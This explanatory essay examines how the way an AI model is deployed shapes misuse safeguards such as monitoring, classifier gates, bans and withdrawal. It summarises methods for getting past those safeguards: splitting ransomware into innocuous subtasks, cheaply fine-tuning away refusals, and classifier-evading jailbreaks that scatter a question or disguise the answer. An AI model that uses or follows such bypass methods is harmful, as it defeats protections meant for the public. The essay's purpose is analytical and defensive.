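# How the way an AI model is deployed decides which safeguards against misuse are possible

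## Where a model runs and who can intervene

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a file of numbers (its parameters, or weights) plus the software that does arithmetic with them. Each time somebody asks a question, a computer has to hold that file and do the arithmetic. The computer may belong to the company that trained the model, to a cloud company such as Amazon, or to the person asking. *Deployment architecture* means where the model runs, who operates it and how requests reach it.

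People sometimes ask models for help with fraud, malicious software or weapons. How a model is deployed strongly affects whether anyone can notice such a request, refuse it, or work out afterwards what happened, because every company that handles a request on its way to the model gets a chance to act on it. A *control point* is a place on that path where some party can observe, refuse, delay or record a request.

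The organisation that trained a model is its *developer*. Whoever runs the model on their machines is its *host*, and an organisation that builds the model into a product, or uses it in its own work, is a *deployer*. OpenAI is all three when someone uses ChatGPT. A hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home is the host, and the developer is no longer involved.

Four architectures cover most use. A developer can publish the weights, so that anyone can download this *open-weight* model and run it. It can keep the weights and offer an *API*, an interface through which other software sends requests to a model on the host's servers. It can run a *hosted app*, a finished product such as ChatGPT, where one company operates both the model and the screen the user types into. Or the model can work as an *agent*, pursuing a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a terminal, while *agent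 software* passes the model's tool requests to real systems and returns the results. (The agent fits this list awkwardly. The model under it still has to run somewhere, so an agent always sits on top of one of the other arrangements.)

### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued for treating this choice as a safety measure. AI researchers had mostly debated which models, code and findings a lab should publish and which it should withhold. Shevlane thought withholding was too blunt, citing Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could generate nothing unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, in which case they could use the model without restriction. Withholding part of the information therefore can't block harmful uses while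 allowing good ones. A developer also can't take published information back or stop the first recipients from passing it on.

But a model is a tool as well as a piece of information, so a developer can let people use it without giving them the file, an arrangement called structured access. This requires *use controls*, which govern who may use the model and for what, and *modification and reproduction controls*, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers, allowed some uses (pulling keywords out of a passage), banned others (spam), and judged the rest case by case. It could enforce these rules because it could monitor traffic and cut users off. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* adds that a developer who controls access this way can also narrow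 or end it if serious harms turn up after launch.

One objection is that this gives developers a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that open release doesn't spread that power either, because each user gains the freedom to use the model as they like but no say in how others use it. On this view, governments or independent bodies could take over decisions about access, but only if there is a controlled interface for them to govern. Shevlane left mostly open how to respect users' privacy while monitoring what they type.

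### One request, four paths

Suppose someone wants a program that collects saved passwords from other people's computers, and asks a model to write it.

On a laptop, the person downloads an open-weight model, installs software to run it, such as Ollama, and types the request. The text stays on the machine. Ollama's *Privacy Policy*, last updated in March 2026, states that the company has no access to prompts or responses that users process locally, though it may collect data such as the app version and request counts. The model's developer learns nothing about the request. The site that distributed the weights may have a record of which account downloaded them, but not of how they were used. The model may refuse, since most developers train models to decline requests like this one, but the user can retrain it until it stops refusing. Any record of the exchange is on the user's own disk, and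 the user can delete it.

Now suppose the person types the same thing into a study-help app that a small firm has built on OpenAI's API. The firm's server receives the text, adds the firm's own instructions and forwards both to OpenAI. The firm sees the request, knows which customer sent it, and can log it or refuse to pass it on. OpenAI also sees the text and can refuse the request, but it doesn't know who the person is because the request arrives under the firm's credentials.

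As a partial fix for this, OpenAI's developer documentation recommends, but does not require, that the firm attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a scrambled version of the customer's ID that lets OpenAI tell users apart without learning who they are. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity beyond certain thresholds can lead OpenAI to suspend access to its most cyber-capable models. The suspension may cover the whole firm and all its customers unless the firm has sent identifiers, in which case OpenAI may suspend only the one user, after human review and warnings. OpenAI's documentation also describes a complete block on an identifier for high-confidence violations, and warns that OpenAI currently has no way to lift one. The block's effectiveness depends on the study-help firm's sign-up checks, because only the firm can stop the blocked person from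 signing up again under another name.

Some traffic passes through another company between the product and the model provider. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that connects products to several providers and forwards these identifiers to the providers.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that many of the safeguards in a developer's own app, such as ChatGPT, may be missing when another firm uses the same model through an API. That firm is then responsible for adding them. The researchers found little or no published research on how many firms do so, or how well.

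In a hosted app there is no hand-off. The company that runs the model also runs the login page, so it sees the text, knows the account and its earlier conversations, and can refuse at any point. It usually has a record too. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that when a user of its consumer products deletes a conversation, it is removed from the chat history immediately and from back-end storage within 30 days. This path has the fewest blind spots. The remaining one is that an account doesn't reliably identify a person, who can always open another.

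Suppose the agent has a bigger job and uses twenty tool calls to write the program, test it, find the staff of some company and email it to them. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits structured requests ("call this tool with these arguments"). Either the customer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. When the customer's code runs the tools, it has to send the results back to the host in a new request. Twenty calls made one at a time therefore take twenty-one requests, each containing the conversation so far.

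That gives the host twenty-one chances to look and to stop. Its view has a hole in it, though. The host receives the customer's description of each tool and whatever result the customer's code returns, and never the code itself. A tool whose description reads "send newsletter" could be sending anything. (For tools that run on Anthropic's own servers, such as web search, the hole closes, because Anthropic performs the operation.)

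Outside services see only part of what the agent does. The email provider sees twenty or thirty unusual messages, and the search provider sees a few searches. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that tool providers in general know only about their own services, while the party running the agent can in principle see everything. Still, the email provider can refuse to send the messages and can close the account, even if the agent runs on a downloaded model that no AI company is watching, and in that respect the agent is easier to catch than a person who only wants text.

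Safeguards can also be built into the agent software. OpenAI advises customers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to check each proposed tool call before it runs, pause risky ones for human approval and keep logs. These measures protect well against an agent's mistakes but do little against deliberate misuse by the person running the software.

### Five interventions and what each needs

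*Usage monitoring* means examining requests and responses for signs of misuse, one at a time or across many. This requires access to the content, which a host normally has, although Chan and colleagues note that a host may choose not to collect or store it out of respect for privacy.

A *classifier gate* is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. It must sit on the request's path, before the answer reaches the user. For example, when a user of OpenAI's API looks suspicious, OpenAI may hold back the start of an answer while extra checks run, and if the checks fail, the user receives none of it. A gate has to read the text briefly, but it doesn't need the user's identity or any stored data. So it still works for customers with *zero data retention* (ZDR), an arrangement under which the host does not store prompts and responses after answering, with stated exceptions.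 OpenAI applies additional request-by-request blocking to these customers.

An *account ban* ends a particular customer's or user's access, so it requires a persistent identity. If that identity doesn't distinguish individual users, as in the study-help app, a ban either fails to stop the person responsible or also cuts off everyone else.

*Withdrawal* means restricting or removing a model after its release, and it depends on continuing control of the weights. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe what a developer with that control can do short of switching a model off. It can block particular users, cap the number of requests, filter outputs, limit how much text the model can take in, or forbid high-stakes applications. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company discovers that people are using its model to run destabilisation campaigns and reimposes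 an hourly limit on everybody except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. They recommend writing such measures into customer contracts in advance, because other firms will rely on the model by the time anyone wants to restrict it. They also say that these measures don't carry over to open models, where restrictions are "largely unenforceable" because people keep the copies they have already downloaded.

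An *audit log* is a lasting record of who did what and when, used to reconstruct events. It must be stored, preferably by someone other than the person under investigation.

Companies often meet some of these conditions but not others. A host whose customers have zero data retention (ZDR) can see requests and intervene as they are processed, but it stores little. The study-help firm knows who its users are but has no control over the weights. A company that distributes a model for download can remove the file from its site, but that doesn't affect people who already have a copy.

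### Release, access and the mixed cases

The labels "open" and "closed" don't tell you which conditions hold. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains why by distinguishing release from access. Releasing a model means making its components available, while access means that people have the hardware, skills and software to use them. The gap between the two can be large. By the paper's early-2025 estimates, running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight high-end graphics processors, worth about $200,000, before the cost of servers. A small version of DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model ran on a personal computer.

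Both count as open releases. But someone who wants to use the Llama model and doesn't have $200,000 will probably rent machines or go through another company's API, and a company that runs an API can monitor, limit and block use. So people can run open-weight models on their own computers, but the bigger the model, the fewer people can do so.

Commercial products also mix architectures. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells Anthropic's Claude models through two services. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes the first, which Anthropic operates. Customers log in and pay through AWS, but their data is processed outside AWS's boundary. AWS operates the second, Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's comparison for customers, AWS alone processes the data and sets the usage limits on Bedrock, while on the Claude Platform both companies process data and Anthropic sets the limits.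 Customers can use either service through an AWS account, but their choice changes which company is in a position to notice misuse.

Even within Bedrock, who can read customers' prompts and outputs has changed as terms and settings changed. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* told customers that model providers could not access the accounts where their models ran. But when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, anyone using it on Bedrock at first had to agree to share prompts and outputs with Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic later withdrew the model for a time, citing a US export control directive. By October, AWS had replaced the sharing requirement. AWS's *Data retention* now says that AWS keeps Fable 5 traffic within its own boundary for up to 30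 days and that Anthropic does not receive it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that AWS may have people review what its classifiers flag. Customers whose settings forbid retention get an error when they call the model, unless they have negotiated an exception.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software for programmers, is another kind of mixed deployment, because the software runs on the user's computer and the model runs elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, every prompt and output crosses the network to the model's host, which may be Anthropic or a cloud company. The user's machine also keeps transcripts in plain text for 30 days by default, so a record may exist there even if the host keeps none. Even when another company hosts the model, the software sends Anthropic the name of each website to check against a blocklist before fetching a page, unless the user turns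 this off. In the version of Claude Code that runs in Anthropic's cloud, all outbound traffic goes through a proxy that logs it and guards against abuse, and the user has no local machine with which to bypass the proxy.

### What "cannot" means

Shevlane's argument suggests that deployment architecture determines which interventions are feasible. This seems almost obvious for the laptop and the hosted app, but the Bedrock episode makes the claim seem too strong. Whether it holds depends largely on what a company means when it says that it could not have intervened.

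Some safeguards are impossible once a model has been downloaded. The developer cannot recall the file, and cannot read prompts typed into the model on a computer with no network connection.

Safeguards are often possible but costly. Hosts can check every request, but Solaiman and colleagues note that managing misuse at high traffic is expensive and that false alarms drive users away. Some safeguards that seem impossible for a model running on a laptop are also possible, at least if the developer plans ahead. Shevlane lists licence keys that expire and weights that work properly only with a secret key, but concedes that such locks are likely to be less secure than control over a server. They also can't protect a model whose weights the developer has already published without them.

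Sometimes a company has the technical and practical means to intervene but has agreed not to. Zero data retention (ZDR) is the clearest case, since the text passes through the host's machines but the host has promised not to store it. The parties can write exceptions into such a promise. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if a session is flagged for a policy violation, even for ZDR customers.

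## Downloaded weights: what remains possible after release

Z.AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its GLM models for anyone to download. In November 2026, it and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, set out which measures in an earlier set of guidelines for advanced AI fail once a model's weights are public (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). For models of intermediate risk, those guidelines relied on checking users' identities, restricting what passes through the API, and overseeing where and how the model runs. All of these require the developer to stay between the user and the model, so they stop working once users can download the weights and run the model themselves.

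Z.AI has an interest in open release, so these admissions are more credible than they would be from a company that sells access to a closed model. The same interest is a reason to examine closely what the framework leaves out. It doesn't cover the risk of people losing control of AI systems, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk.

### The five interventions after a download

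Developers lose usage monitoring first, since they can't see what happens on users' machines. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect sources of information, such as how people abuse similar models behind APIs, which modified versions people post publicly, and warnings that companies share with each other. Developers can learn from these what kinds of misuse to expect, but Tse and colleagues concede that they don't make up for the lost monitoring.

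An account ban can't stop someone from using weights they have already downloaded, because running the file doesn't require an account. A model hub (a site such as Hugging Face, where developers post weights) can close the account that downloaded the model, but this only stops that account from downloading it again. Lack of skill isn't much of a barrier either. Tse and colleagues sort users into four groups, from ordinary people who run whatever they find to organisations with resources like a developer's, and point out that the first group can benefit from the work of the others. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and post the altered version for anyone to download.

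A classifier gate is optional once the weights are released. Some developers publish a guard model with the weights to screen prompts and answers, but anyone running the model at home can leave it off. If the study-help firm from earlier runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it probably wants the gate, and its customers can't remove it because the firm is the host. So the gate still protects against accidents and misuse by a deployer's customers, but not against misuse by whoever controls the machine.

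Whoever runs a downloaded model also decides whether to keep audit logs. A hospital that runs one on its own servers may log every request for its own reasons. Someone planning a crime has no reason to keep a record, and an investigator looking for one has to get hold of the computer.

A developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once people have downloaded them. The framework assigns models to a green, yellow or red zone. For a published model that turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework provides no recall procedure, only "ecosystem-level responses". A hub can delist the model (remove its files), but people who already have copies can upload them elsewhere. Delisting still has some effect on people who lack the skill to alter a model themselves and need a ready-made version, though very little on anyone who planned ahead.

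Repairs to an open-weight model, like recalls, depend on the people who hold copies. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but people have to choose to install it, and those exploiting the flaw won't install it. A host can fix a flaw in a model behind an API for every customer at once.

### Two specimens of malware

In August 2025 the security company ESET reported ransomware it named PromptLock (ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment). PromptLock contained plain-English instructions rather than the usual attack code. It sent these instructions to a language model and ran the scripts the model wrote. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss:20b, running locally through Ollama.

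Nobody had been attacked with PromptLock. ESET (2025) added an update on 3 September, after researchers got in touch to say that it closely resembled their academic prototype. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirms that PromptLock came from the university's engineering school.

Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) designed the prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* to work with any language model, but tested it only with open ones. They gave two reasons. First, cloud providers block requests related to ransomware and may revoke the key or suspend the account of a customer who makes them. Second, anyone with ordinary hardware could download an open model and repeat the attack without depending on another company.

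The model's own training did little to stop the attackers. They broke the attack into small programming tasks, each worded like a legitimate request, so the model never received the whole plan. They did not use a jailbreak. The model refused a few times, on tasks such as destroying files.

The second specimen used a commercial API. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, which Google's analysts identified in early June 2025. It is a dropper, a program that installs other software on a victim's computer. It carried a key to the API for Gemini, Google's model, and used it to request new code that antivirus software would be less likely to recognise. One version prompted Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour.

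PROMPTFLUX was also unfinished. Its author had disabled the part that would update the program, and Google judged that it couldn't yet compromise a victim's device or network. The author is unknown, although the file names resembled those that financially motivated criminals use.

Google disabled the assets associated with PROMPTFLUX and used what it had learned to strengthen its classifiers and the model itself. These improvements were more effective because the malware's author had set it to call the latest version of a Gemini model, probably so that it would keep working when Google retired older ones. The malware would therefore also be subject to any refusals Google had added.

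OpenAI could not take equivalent steps against PromptLock because it had no key to revoke and no traffic to study. It could train its next open-weight model to refuse such requests, but PromptLock could keep using existing copies of gpt-oss:20b, which would go on answering them. That left antivirus companies and the owners of the computers under attack to act against the program.

(PromptLock had a practical weakness. SecurityWeek pointed out that Ollama would have to be running on the victim's system, which takes resources that typical computers don't have. The NYU design also allows for a model on the attacker's own server. That removes the hardware problem, but it gives defenders a network connection to look for and block.)

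Neither program had done any damage, so the comparison shows who could intervene but not how much harm the interventions prevented. Google's report also describes a third program, PROMPTSTEAL, which APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used against Ukraine to collect documents and system information. Google Threat Intelligence Group said this was the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in live operations. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. APT28 didn't run the model locally. Instead, the malware sent its requests to Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen credentials.

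Alibaba therefore could not intervene, just as OpenAI could not with PromptLock. The operator of the API was in much the same position as Google. It could refuse the requests or cancel the credentials, although cancelling stolen credentials also cuts off the customer they belong to. So the one specimen that attackers deployed used an open-weight model, but through an API whose operator could block its requests.

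### Who can still act

According to Tse and colleagues, the parties that can still intervene after a model's weights are released are mainly the platforms that distribute or host the model and its downstream deployers. The largest open-weight models need hardware so expensive that most people have to use them through a host, which gives hosts more opportunity to intervene. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

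A customer banned by one hosting company can move to another that offers the same model. A customer can also rent a machine from a cloud company and install the model on it, in which case the company can see that the machine is in use but can't see the prompts. Only the largest models require hardware that most people lack. The model that PromptLock used is small enough to run on a good personal computer.

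Host monitoring also reduces privacy. Some people choose open-weight models so that no company reads what they type, and they lose that privacy when they use a host that monitors its customers.

A developer has more options before it publishes the weights. The framework's example is Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could still have stopped the release, and defenders had some time with the model before everyone else did.

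Because few safeguards work after release, Tse and colleagues want developers to be stricter beforehand. The developer of a closed model can assess it with its filters and monitoring in place, but the developer of an open-weight model should assess the most that a skilled, well-funded attacker could get out of the weights by retraining them. They therefore recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

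Gated downloads are a compromise in which the developer or the hub approves each person who asks for the files. This keeps out casual users and creates a list of recipients, but any recipient can pass the files on. Users can also ignore a licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. A licence probably restrains a company with a legal department more than an army or a criminal. The framework also cites evidence that restrictions on an original model don't reliably carry over when somebody modifies it and uploads the new version.

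Developers can also try to make a model recognisable. A *fingerprint* is a signal in the weights that lets a developer show that a modified model derives from its own. A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in a text or picture that marks it as the work of a particular model. Tse and colleagues report that people can defeat both with some effort, for example by retraining the model until the watermark disappears, but still consider them useful because they make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators trace a model or text afterwards. Neither technique stops misuse as it happens, and a fingerprint is useful only once the investigator has a copy of the suspect model.

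The framework also leaves open who is responsible for a model that somebody has modified for harmful purposes. Under European rules, however, a company that changes a model substantially can become its legal provider.

### Safeguards inside the weights

The only safeguards certain to come with a downloaded model are those in the weights themselves, meaning what the model has or hasn't learned. Users can undo a model's refusal training by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it a little more on examples they choose.

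Removing a model's safety training has been cheap for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects earlier results, including an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 in computing costs. Another group needed only about a hundred examples to do it.

Researchers have since proposed dozens of ways to make safety training harder to undo. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well such defences work by running nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had a published defence built in. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging, on the reasoning that a real attacker would do the same. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with high scores for compliant, specific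 and convincing answers. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a compliant model that has lost much of its ability is of little use to a criminal.

All 21 models failed, with worst-case scores above 0.74. For the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters, the worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller trial, fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 64 harmful examples was enough to bring its score to 0.93.

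One of the five defended models, built with the TAR method, lowered the worst case by 0.12. But even before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

Some of these defences help against weaker attacks. When the researchers limited the attacker to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a tuned version of one defence, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of an eight-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.07. People also damage safety training by accident. In the same experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A defence that fails against a determined attacker may therefore still protect a company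 that only wants to adapt a model to its own documents.

#### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. A more durable approach is to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing documents related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. In one version, they removed every document flagged by a keyword list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. In another, for the final phase, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

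The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models resisted the attack substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training.

But O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps isn't very much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for little extra cost. They think good training material is harder to get. The question sets and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to make and covered only relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, whereas an attacker would have to assemble material on the dangerous knowledge itself.

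Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage that contained the answer, and an agent that can search the web could find such passages. A second defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, blocked the models from answering this way. Nothing the researchers tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

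Rathi and Radford (2026), in the later paper *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, since an otherwise harmless article may contain two dangerous sentences. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text about as poorly as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of only about 30. The token-filtered models also did no better than guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

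The factor of 7,000 compares one training run with another, so it doesn't measure how much work an attacker needs to reverse the filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, came closer to measuring that. They also used medicine, training models with up to about a billion parameters on data from which they had removed the documents most related to it. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step in the opposite direction, to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens of fine-tuning it needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

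At the largest size, the model with only document filtering needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A model whose medical knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after training needed 150,000, and one with token-level filtering needed 230,000. The model trained with the additional backward steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as the model with only document filtering. This advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model.

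This is a big relative improvement, but from a very low base. Glarou and Jaggi note that 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training, and every method they tested failed within the budget they allowed the attacker.

These numbers may differ so much from the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the two experiments measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, which it can probably learn to do better quickly by picking up vocabulary and style. Neither experiment used a model anywhere near the frontier or tested truly dangerous knowledge.

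#### Skills are harder to remove than facts

Even a perfect filter on training data would work better against some dangers than others. Biology involves many specific facts that a model is unlikely to work out without being trained on them. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that cyberattacks often depend instead on reasoning about a system and writing code for it. If a developer deletes all known malware from the training data, a model that is good at programming may still be able to write new malware. Removing its programming ability would eliminate most of the model's usefulness.

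The evidence on other kinds of data is thinner. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers don't yet understand which capabilities this kind of filtering works for, or how to do it effectively at scale. The PromptLock prototype fits Zhuo and colleagues' argument. It needed a model that could write short scripts to list, copy and encrypt files, and it is hard to see what data anyone could have filtered out to prevent that ability.

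### What users gain from the same facts

Many of the benefits of open weights come from the same properties that defeat the safeguards. A developer that can't see prompts can't leak them, sell them or hand them to a court. Tse and colleagues mention users whose data has to stay on particular premises and users with no reliable internet connection. For a clinic with patient records, a local model offers something that a promise from a host doesn't, because the clinic doesn't have to trust anyone to keep it. (The clinic still has to secure its own machines, and if it connects the model to a search engine, the searches leave the building.)

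A developer that can't withdraw a model also can't take it away from people who rely on it. A company that has built its work around an API can lose access because of a policy change, a mistaken ban or a government order. Nobody can cut off a company that has its own copy of the weights. This protection has some value, especially in countries that have no influence over the few companies and governments that control the leading closed models. Shevlane rightly objected, however, that open release gives each user freedom but no say in how others use the model.

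Outside researchers also benefit, because some research requires looking at a model's internal workings, which an API doesn't normally expose. For example, Hossain and colleagues could attack the 21 models in *TamperBench* only because they had the weights. The models' developers couldn't prevent anyone from getting these results, though they may dislike them.

Defenders can run open-weight models on their own infrastructure to look for vulnerabilities and respond to attacks, without revealing their weak points to a supplier. Zhuo and colleagues think that AI-driven attacks are inevitable and that defenders should go further by building AI agents that can attack, to learn what real attackers will do. They would confine these agents to audited test environments. But their proposal relies on restricting access to the offensive agents, and they argue in the same paper that such restrictions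 fail once capable models are widely available.

Economic benefits are plausible but harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight AI itself, so they had to infer its value from research on open-source software and open science.

### A lead of a few months

Controls on a closed model prevent less misuse if an equally capable open-weight model is available. Özcan and colleagues report that in 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites estimates of 6 to 12 months, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lag at "only several months". Both rely on research from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have changed since. Open-weight models seem to have caught up a good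 deal, but the estimates used different methods, so they don't give an exact rate.

Suppose a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of software flaw, and its developer lets only trusted customers use this ability. If open-weight models are six months behind, anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability half a year later. How much this delay helps depends on what people do with the time. Software companies can fix a lot of flaws in six months if they know where to look. Preparing for a new biological threat may take much longer, so the same delay would improve safety less there.

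For some attackers, the delay is probably longer than the time an open model takes to match a closed one on a benchmark, because the strongest open-weight models need expensive hardware and fine-tuning them takes skill. But someone with the hardware and skill can fine-tune a model once and share the result.

Controls on closed models also catch people who could have used open-weight ones. Capable open-weight models were already available in 2025, but hackers working for several governments still used Gemini. An Iranian group asked it for help with a script that contained the address of the group's own command server and an encryption key. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, this helped Google disrupt the whole campaign. Google would not have received this information if the group had used a local model. This advantage may shrink as open-weight models improve and attackers learn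 from such mistakes and realize, as the NYU researchers already had, that no provider can report them for what they do with a local model.

The size of the gap also affects decisions about the next open release. A common test is *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already get. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528, performed comparably, so gpt-oss-120b added little marginal risk.

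But every developer can use this reasoning in turn. Tse and colleagues warn that the small risks added by each release can add up to a large one, even if every single release looked acceptable. They ask developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time, but a developer that decides after such a review to hold a model back can't make the others do the same. Özcan and colleagues point out that a model one company considers too dangerous to release openly can come from another company with hardly any testing.

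## One model behind two gates: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

A developer that doesn't release a model's weights can offer the same model to different people on different terms. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos. It has kept this arrangement through two updates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the 5.1 versions released in September share "identical model weights", and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) makes much the same claim for the November versions.

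The products therefore differ in the software that runs around the model. A thief who copied the weights from Anthropic's servers would get the model without that software, and the model's training would be the only remaining safeguard against misuse.

Fable's extra safeguards cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own. Anthropic is concerned about cybersecurity because the model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In biology, Anthropic tested whether the model could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The model beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. Gene therapy researchers want that ability, but someone designing a dangerous virus might want it too.

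### From prompt to answer

Fable's safeguards are classifier gates. Anthropic's researchers have published two papers on earlier gates of this kind that covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For example, it allows explanations of school chemistry but blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers used a language model without safety training to write example requests and answers of both kinds. They then had these examples translated, paraphrased and combined with known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the list and repeat the process, without waiting to collect real cases of misuse.

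The gate uses two classifiers. The input classifier checks the prompt, and if it flags the prompt, the model doesn't start writing an answer. Otherwise the model writes its answer one token at a time, and after each token the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When the estimate passes a set threshold, the server stops the answer.

Checking an answer during generation lets people read it as the model writes it. But the classifier has to judge unfinished text, and the server can't take back words it has already sent. Small implementation faults matter too. During testing, one participant seemed to have beaten the whole system, until the researchers found that the server could send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer.

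The developer decides what happens after a flag. The server can block the answer. Fable instead *falls back*, meaning a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, Opus 5 by August) answers in its place and Anthropic tells the user. People with innocent questions still get a decent answer, but people with bad intentions may get one too, subject to the weaker model's own safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. The server can also log the flag. This doesn't stop misuse by itself, but it lets the host count flags per account and ban accounts that collect too many.

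### Reading the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the 2025 design that turned up in further testing. One attack scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and asked the model to put them together. Another told the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that never saw the question.

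Such tricks also make the model perform worse. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

To fix this, they used an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer as it is being generated, together with the question. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute, they put a classifier that needs little of it in front of one that needs more. The first classifier can flag too many exchanges, since a flag only sends the exchange to the second classifier for closer checking.

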